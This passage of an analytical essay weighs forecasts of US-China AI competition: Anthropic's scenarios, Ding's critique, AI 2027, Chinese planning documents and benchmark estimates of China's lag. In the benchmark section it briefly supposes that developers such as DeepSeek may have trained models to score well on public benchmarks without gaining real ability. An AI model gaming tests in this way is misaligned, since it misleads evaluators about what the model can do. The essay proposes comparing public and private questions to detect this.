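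Anthropic claims that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese Communist Party "would have had first access" to it. If a Chinese newspaper wrote that Washington had first access to Mythos because an American company built it, most Americans would want to know which law or contract gave the government that right. China has rules that require some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, so Anthropic may be relying on a real difference between the two countries. But it does not cite these rules, and they may not cover AI laboratories.

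### When "China" is several actors

The claim about first access also depends on treating the party and a company as one actor. Anthropic's own evidence suggests that their interests often differ. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. But party officials and state media have suggested that the controls are futile.

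Anthropic accepts the executive's statement and suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but the executive has a motive too, because cloud companies want Beijing to let them import chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, though several had planned to order it. The regulator wanted them to buy from Chinese chipmakers, even though they wanted good chips quickly.

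Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves important machines outside the party-state's territory. Companies also installed OpenClaw on people's phones despite official warnings.

Careless wording can hide the differences between Chinese actors even in an accurate report. In August 2023 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". Its examples were smuggling, buying chips just below the legal limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. An AI safety researcher objected that no single body had done all of this under one plan. Smugglers wanted a profit, companies wanted computing power, and the government wanted an industry of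 its own. The researcher added that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's, although writers usually describe the competition as between countries.

Other readers replied that governments influence AI through subsidies and export controls, and that a country can expect to benefit from its companies' success through taxes, jobs and useful technology. These are sensible reasons to care where a company is based, but a forecaster who has them in mind should say so, because taxing Alibaba's profits is a very different route to power from having the army seize its models. People who follow American politics can also fill in the arguments behind a phrase like "the US decided", but few of them know enough to do the same for China.

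Treating China as a single actor is most reasonable in an emergency. The party-state can probably override a company more easily than Washington can, and it might do so if it came to see AI as decisive for its survival. *AI 2027* handles this better than the other two scenarios because it gives the takeover of Chinese laboratories a date, has it last about a year and includes some resistance from companies. In the ending where the Americans slow down, their president also uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of five companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The power to commandeer companies is therefore not a reason to treat only China as a single actor.

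### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper two weeks after it came out in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He compares the company to a church whose members trust its special wisdom and ignore contrary evidence. He questions seven of the paper's assumptions, and most of his criticism is about errors and self-interest rather than prejudice.

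Ding's most important objection is about how quickly a new ability spreads through an army or an economy. Anthropic writes that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and he found that they took decades to have their full effect. Electricity changed armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics, because large organisations had to change how they worked before they could use it well.

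The country with the better model may not be the first to use it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a model three months before an American one, but the Chinese army takes nine months longer than the American army to adopt it. The American army would then have the new capability six months earlier. Ding thinks China is often slow to adopt technology. Its companies use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud providers. If he is right, Anthropic overestimates China when it imagines that Chinese companies and the Chinese army will adopt AI faster than their American counterparts.

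AI might spread faster than electricity did, especially if it starts to improve itself. One reader objected that Ding barely considers this possibility. Ding does discuss a small OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. But the experience of three engineers is little evidence of how a far more capable system would spread. Anthropic can point to a better example, in which Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Some software tasks can change within weeks, but an army that has to buy drones, train soldiers and rewrite its plans will probably take much longer.

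Ding also mocks Anthropic for moving its prediction of transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028. This criticism is weaker than it looks because Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which allows for their arrival in 2027.

The word "dogma" is also a little too strong. Anthropic admits that its estimate of the gap is uncertain, responds to some objections to export controls, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It also quotes Chinese researchers and executives, though mostly where they support its case. Ding's complaint that there are only two scenarios is stronger, and he is fair in conceding that China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities partly support the claim about first access.

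### How Chinese writers retold *AI 2027*

Chinese writers were discussing *AI 2027* within a day of its release. Nine Chinese-language articles, videos and discussions from the first few days treated its account of China in different ways. Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, carried the same article, whose timeline left out every event involving China. Someone posted part of a long interview with two of the scenario's authors to the video site Bilibili, but the excerpt ended before the section on a race with China. A blogger who called the scenario science fiction kept China's theft of the model and even mentioned Taiwan.

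Many of the writers who left China out were probably avoiding trouble with censors. However, the party-state had not blocked the *AI 2027* website, even though the scenario also describes conflict inside the party. If officials had regarded AGI as an urgent matter of national security, they might have controlled the discussion more tightly. But the lack of tighter control is weak evidence about what they thought, because most of the posts had few readers and Chinese censors tend to concentrate on material that could bring crowds onto the streets.

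A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, and some thought the scenario was meant to influence American policy. A writer for Tencent News objected more lightly, asking whether China, which wakes up in 2026 in the scenario, had not already done so ahead of schedule. Nine items cannot show what Chinese people in general think of the scenario, but some Chinese readers did notice the pattern that American critics complain about.

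### The authors' defences

Any scenario has to simplify, and *AI 2027* would be hard to read if it followed every ministry in Beijing. It uses a fictional company, DeepCent, to stand for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others so as not to single one out, and it treats American companies the same way. The need to simplify is a good reason to invent a company, but a weaker reason to write that "China" steals something, since "Chinese intelligence" would take only one more word.

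Kokotajlo and his colleagues can also reply that the Americans in their scenario behave at least as badly as the Chinese leaders. They say they aim for accuracy and hope the events they describe will not happen. In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development. It is therefore hard to accuse them of wanting a race.

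In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) compares both Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* to prophecies about the end of the world. He points out that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory, which gives them an incentive to promote such stories. He is right about the incentive, but he says little about whether the scenarios portray China accurately. He rejects them mainly because he thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving.

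Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both say that concern about authoritarian power is not prejudice. Aschenbrenner writes that he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and democracies can correct their mistakes. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and worries about any powerful authoritarian government with advanced AI. These are good answers to the charge of Sinophobia, but anyone who fears unchecked power should also ask what an American president or company might do with a large lead. *AI 2027* does this at length. Aschenbrenner recognises the temptation such a lead would create and trusts the American constitution. Anthropic's two scenarios do not address the question.

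### How the predictions about China have fared

Most of *AI 2027*'s predictions about China are for 2027, so it is too early to judge them. Its 2025 corrections to the main text deal with the speed of AI progress and leave the story about China unchanged. In July it added a year and a half to its median forecast for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. In November it added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

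AI 2027's prediction that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026 fits reasonably well with Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months". AI 2027 was also right to predict large-scale smuggling, if American prosecutors can prove their charge that three people diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Its prediction that China would nationalise AI research looks less accurate. Anthropic describes DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot as separate companies, and would have had every reason to mention a national merger if it knew of one. But in the scenario, the party acts because rapid AI progress alarms it, so if progress is slower than predicted, nationalisation may still come later.

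Aschenbrenner's most definite prediction about China has passed its deadline. In June 2024, he wrote that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The prediction is hard to score because a successful theft might never become public and some laboratories may have improved their security since. When Anthropic explained in May 2026 how Chinese laboratories had stayed close to American ones, it blamed distillation and access to American chips, and did not mention stolen breakthroughs of the kind he had predicted.

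## Whether the Chinese state is racing to build AGI

Aschenbrenner admitted that he did "not know the intentions of the CCP", and almost no one else who writes about Chinese AI knows them either. Outsiders have no access to Politburo meetings, so they infer what the party-state wants from its plans, its spending and the remarks of Chinese executives. To conclude that "China is racing to AGI", a forecaster has to show that the government wants to lead in AI, that it counts AGI as part of leading, that it is putting money and chips into AGI in particular, and that it is hurrying to get there before the United States. The Chinese government has said openly since 2017 that it wants to lead, but this is evidence for only the first of these four claims.

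### Two American claims about a Chinese project

In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. The phrase implies a secret programme with central direction, enormous spending and a single goal, like the American one that built the first atomic bombs. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

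Both accounts are second-hand, so Altman's exact words are uncertain. The failed search also does not prove that there was no secret project in 2017. But a project of that size would have had nine years to produce something, and the best-known Chinese models have come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence of this and described the result in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend an American project.

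Lovely leaves open the possibility that China is racing, but argues that if Helberg had solid evidence, it would have been in the report. He also found mistakes that make the Commission seem to lack technical expertise, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". The Commission's definition of AGI is worse, because it requires systems to be "as good as or better than" humans and also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are very different thresholds, and Helberg did not say which one China was racing towards.

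Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a better argument in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. A country can have good reasons to be first even if its rival has not started, so Kuiken's argument neither depends on Helberg's claim nor supports it.

A Chinese analyst who had used Helberg's method on the United States would have mistaken the recommendation of one official body, the Commission, for the policy of the whole American government. The Commission had publicly called for a government AGI project, which is more than anyone had found in a Chinese policy document. But it only gives advice, and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, later dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

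### What Chinese planners have written

Lovely points out that the State Council's 2017 plan set a modest economic target for 2030. The plan called for a trillion-yuan AI industry, which he converts to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, while the data company Statista projected an American AI market of $224 billion in 2030. China could therefore hit its target and still have a smaller AI industry than the United States. This is evidence that the planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind, although they were writing five years before ChatGPT and may have changed their minds since.

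The government's main plan for using AI is the AI+ Initiative, set out in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The State Council wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The document lists uses in farming, factories, elder care, schools and local government. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. But the State Council asks for new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help anyone trying to build AGI.

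China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions general AI. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had done so before. That claim depends on the translation. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the same Chinese phrase had been in AI plans since 2017.

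China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about 140 pages long and mentions general AI in less than half a sentence: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which the post translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, describes the government as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", and "towards" suggests a destination more strongly than the original does. The translation therefore makes the government sound slightly more determined than the Chinese text does.

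The planners use much stronger language about other technologies. For computer chips, machine tools and basic software, they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". They also promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", a firmer commitment than exploring paths. But this promise appears in a list of brain science projects, beside the treatment of brain diseases, and has attracted far less attention than the half-sentence on general AI. It may reflect a disagreement about how to build AGI, since several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will be enough and think a general intelligence would have to act in the physical world.

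The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the planners may not have had Silicon Valley's AGI in mind. Transformer uses both this broad meaning and the phrase's absence from the AI+ Initiative as evidence against a race, but the two points weaken each other. If the phrase only means versatile software, its absence is weak evidence of whether Beijing wants a superhuman machine.

A state project to build AGI by the American method would need a great deal of compute under central control. Transformer found no concerted move in that direction. In the Five-Year Plan, the planners mostly favor the opposite approach, with "market-oriented construction and operation" of computing infrastructure, more leasing of compute, and lower costs for small companies. They also promise "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters, which suggests that they had not yet committed to building a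 giant national one. The phrase does not necessarily signal weak interest, since they also use it for a lunar research station.

China's planned national computing network would send work to idle data centres, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. Local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without enough customers or electricity. The plan can look like centralisation because Beijing would control more of the scheduling, but companies could still own the machines and decide what to train on them.

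China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, thinks the comparison has limits. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she writes that for Beijing, AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". She still expects the government to concentrate on self-reliance and on spreading AI through the economy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches a similar conclusion, but presents the five-year plan as a warning to the United States and Europe.

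### Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Americans are the ones racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks American companies are racing one another and using China as the excuse. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, make the argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. The leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. In April 2025 China also passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, which does not fit well with a plan to take over their laboratories.

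American AI companies, by contrast, have said they want to build AGI and are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race "is being run between U.S. companies". The companies also cite the race in their lobbying.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes another work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is about who tells the story, and it could be true even if China were racing, because a secretive government would not advertise a crash programme and most of the talk about it would come from abroad.

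Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is also more moderate than the title of that work, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, suggests. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he accepts that the leader in AI might at some point be able to keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage. He uses the word "fiction" for the claim that China is already racing for that advantage.

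Transformer's article does not count as independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with him and others. It adds that Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and a large company such as Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue, so it would be fairer to compare Alibaba with Google.

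Low spending may also reflect a lack of resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scale. Perhaps Beijing would join a race if chips and capital were less scarce. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence shows that the Chinese state was not mounting an American-style AGI effort in 2025, but it doesn't fully establish whether the reason was a lack of interest or a lack of chips.

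Better evidence about China's interest in an AI race comes from Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. In 2024 he met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to a summary by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Lovely added to his article, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were confident that if Americans built something important, China could copy it a few years later and sell it more cheaply. Hsu's testimony carries some weight because he usually argues that outsiders underestimate China. But the account is third-hand, predates DeepSeek's R1, and includes the generalisation that Chinese scientific culture discourages daring research, which is close to the stereotype that the Chinese can only copy.

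*Against racing to AGI* (2025), another critique of racing, holds that even the United States is not in a race yet, despite American rhetoric. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. The case that American companies are racing is much stronger, because they say they want to build AGI and are spending heavily to do it.

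### The case that the Chinese state is racing

A defender of the race narrative can accept that Beijing wants AI in every factory and still think it is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing has combined the spread of applications and the pursuit of AGI into a "single, state-directed project", and that it was already interested in general AI when it wrote the 2017 plan.

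Adopting AI and developing AGI can support each other. Companies that sell AI to factories earn money for research, gather data and create demand for Chinese chips. But almost any Chinese policy can be made to fit the argument that adoption is part of an AGI project. If subsidies for farm robots and research on language models both count as part of that project, it is hard to imagine what Beijing could do that would count against the argument.

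The AGI ambitions of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are stronger evidence. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go too far if they mean that only American companies are trying to build AGI.

A company's goal could become the state's, though it is not automatically so. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan gives companies a greater role in national decisions about technology. Leading companies would also get more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects. If Alibaba used that influence to argue for AGI, the state might fund an AGI programme.

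State money for chips is weaker evidence of a race to AGI. Large Chinese banks have been lending more to technology companies, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative firms by around 30%, and the Five-Year Plan makes AI chips a priority. But after Washington restricted China's access to foreign chips, a government that wanted AI only for hospitals and factories would also have needed its own chips. The Bank of China funding for AI that Amadori and colleagues cite is open to the same doubt.

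They also cite reports of travel warnings for Chinese AI leaders. Beijing may want to keep valuable knowledge in the country, or fear that foreign governments will detain Chinese executives. In either case, it regards these people as important. But if Washington told the heads of American chip companies to stay out of China, few Americans would infer that the US government had a secret AGI project.

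In 2026 Beijing's language about AI in general became much more ambitious. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one. The planners write of winning the "strategic initiative" amid fierce international competition, and Chorzempa sees striking similarities to the Trump administration's AI plan. But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with such successful models.

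The party-state is plainly competing with the United States over AI, especially over chips. The change on AGI in 2026 amounted to half a sentence.

### What would show that Beijing had joined a race

Evidence is most useful when one theory makes it much more likely than the other does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the party-state is racing to AGI. A government in a race might mention general AI in its five-year plan 90% of the time, and a government not in a race 60% of the time. A mention should then raise the forecaster's estimate from 20% to only about 27%. If a government in a race would take some other action 60% of the time, and one not in a race only 3% of the time, seeing that action should raise the estimate from 20% to about 83%. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to actions that would make little sense without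 a race than to phrases in plans.

One such action would be to centralise compute, which Transformer describes as a precondition for a serious state-led AGI effort. In AI 2027, the Chinese government does this by merging the country's laboratories. In reality, Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors remained separate companies in 2026, and the planners were still calling for a market in compute. A national cluster would be weak evidence of a race if it were built for general use, and much stronger evidence if the state paid for it and reserved it for one laboratory's attempt at AGI.

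A deadline, a budget or a responsible agency would also be evidence of a race to build AGI. The State Council set numerical targets for the adoption of AI agents, but the clause on general AI has no date or budget. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that even a vague clause matters because Beijing uses five-year plans to decide which provincial leaders to promote. The participant expected more concrete policies within months. Policies that reward officials for the number of local firms using AI would support the view that Beijing mainly wants adoption, while policies that reward progress towards AGI would weaken it.

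Beijing could also order companies to stop releasing their best models. A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to let foreigners download its companies' most advanced models. So far, the government has supported open-source AI through the AI+ Initiative, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released strong open-weight models. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves companies free to keep models closed. If Alibaba did so to make more money, that would reveal little about the state's strategy, but a government order covering several companies would strongly suggest that the strategy had changed.

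The shortage of chips makes Beijing's intentions harder to judge. If Chinese companies could buy many more advanced chips and the state steered most of them towards factories, hospitals and small firms, Ng's explanation that the companies lacked the means to race would be less convincing. If the state steered them towards a few very large training runs instead, the low spending of 2025 would look more like a lack of means than a lack of interest. Washington still restricts sales, so nobody has been able to test this properly.

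Even strong evidence that Beijing is not racing now would not rule out its starting later. Gwern expects that if the United States built AGI first and demonstrated it, Xi Jinping would declare an emergency and start a Chinese programme at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race narrative alone might make Beijing feel compelled to join.

Public documents also cannot rule out a secret project, since the original Manhattan Project was itself secret. But a secret AGI project would still need many advanced chips, and Chinese cloud companies complain that they cannot get enough of them. If Alibaba and ByteDance suddenly lost chips they had already bought, and no new data centre accounted for them, Altman's old claim would be worth re-examining.

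## How far behind China is said to be, and how far it is

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months on most broad tests of ability. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated China. In 2019 many people thought China was close to leading the world in AI. By about 2023 some thought China hardly mattered, and after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 others said it had caught up.

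### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and works out how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months in data to December 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four. American companies built every leading model in that period.

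A gap in points does not convert neatly into months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which eight points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag was shorter partly because American companies had just sped up, raising their best score from about 150 to 159 between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026. When the leaders improve faster, a follower that stays four months behind trails by more points.

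The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. The American model closest to it in ability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance.

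*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two Chinese models with older American ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's headline figure is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the main simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so its lag there was longer than seven months.

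AISI warned that its result might not hold for the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. A later test with CAISI supports that warning. It scored models on how far they got towards exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. According to The Decoder, leading American models averaged 76.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July.

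All these lags are measured backwards, from today's best Chinese model to the date when an American company first had one as good. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) also estimates when a Chinese company will match today's best American model. By extending the trend in Epoch's index, scaling01 predicts that a Chinese model will equal Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. The backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index was only about five months. The 11-month figure is much less certain because it assumes that the trend continues.

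The most recent estimate appears in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which cites an Epoch report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also reports that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on chips and distillation.

| Who measured | Chinese models | Ability | Lag in months |
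|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Ahmed, citing Epoch | GLM-5.3, November 2026 | General | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report implied that V4 Pro was two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a 2024 mathematics contest, so it could no longer show a difference between them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

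DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro to do well on famous public benchmarks, which would raise its scores more than its usefulness. But V4 Pro might just be better at mathematics than at long programming jobs. To find out, researchers would need to compare its results on public and private questions that test the same skill. If it did well only on the public ones, that would suggest DeepSeek trained it for the benchmarks. American companies have the same incentive, so researchers should test their models the same way.

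Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 have a similar problem. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested hacking or long documents. K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Even independent indexes disagreed about K3. Its lag was about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

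Percentages add to the confusion. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, another benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) called this gap a record low. But 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, which could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the last points are to gain. Seven weeks later, Ahmed reported scores of 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, a difference of 28%.

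The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it might prefer to find those models lagging. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model about six months behind in general and four months behind in hacking. The British figure for the same model was four to seven months, so CAISI does not seem to have exaggerated the gap.

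### Open release

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries partly means comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Among open-weight models alone, Chinese models have sometimes been ahead. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores about 141 on Epoch's index. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released a larger open-weight model that scores about 146.

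Release dates can also mislead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited launch, and scaling01 suspects that other American companies were also holding back stronger models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release a model, release dates make the lag look shorter than it is, but outsiders do not know how long Chinese companies wait.

There is a smaller bias in the other direction. The British testers think they slightly underestimated the open-weight models because they did not try to get the best possible performance from them. A criminal or a foreign army with time to adapt a downloaded model might get better performance from it.

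### Compute, revenue and adoption

China appears much further behind when measured by compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. By these estimates, OpenAI used roughly 11 times as much compute for a model that scores less than two points higher. But Moonshot's model came out almost six months later, and developers learn to get more from the same compute over time. It can also take less compute to copy an advance than to discover it, especially if a developer can distil a rival's model.

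China also looks weaker in revenue than in benchmark scores. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in China and companies keep cutting prices.

Low prices reduce revenue but help adoption, and Chinese companies are catching up in users faster than in revenue. In the British tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but that may not matter to a business with simple needs.

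A forecaster therefore has to choose the measure that fits the prediction. Hacking tests are relevant to a prediction about cyberattacks, while adoption matters more to one about economic growth. A prediction of economic dominance needs much more support than benchmark scores.

### Predictions that China was about to lead

Vanian (2019) wrote in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* that, "according to conventional wisdom", China "is close to becoming the world's leader" in AI. In 2018, the *South China Morning Post* had credited China with an edge in academic papers, patents and funding. Neither article gave a date by which China would lead, but no Chinese model reached the frontier from 2023, when Epoch's data begin, to the end of 2025.

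Jeffrey Ding, who later criticised Anthropic's scenarios, told Vanian in 2019 that people were exaggerating China's strength. China had more AI patents and papers, but foreign researchers cited American ones more often, which suggested that many of China's were less important. Counts of Chinese AI workers were unreliable because some of those counted may have had only technical certificates. Commentators also emphasised a Chinese database of more than a billion faces but rarely mentioned that the FBI had one with over 640 million.

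Ding also rejected the belief that Chinese people do not care about privacy. He said they worried a great deal about companies misusing their data, even if the government had wide powers to collect it. Craig Smith's argument that year, that Confucian docility would give China more data for AI, depended on the belief Ding rejected. The data advantage Smith expected has not been very useful for language models. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, developers in both countries train largely on the same public internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Surveillance footage may still help with face recognition, which was a larger part of AI in 2019.

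Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks Americans still make this kind of mistake by treating Beijing's ambitions as achievements and its resources as capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, although people cite famous researchers who have returned to China.

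Some of Qian's counterarguments are less convincing. She notes that China trails the United States in electricity per person, but a data centre needs a large supply in one place, and the national average is a poor measure of that. Her main point still holds, because anyone who wants to know how good Chinese models are can test them.

### Predictions that China could not compete

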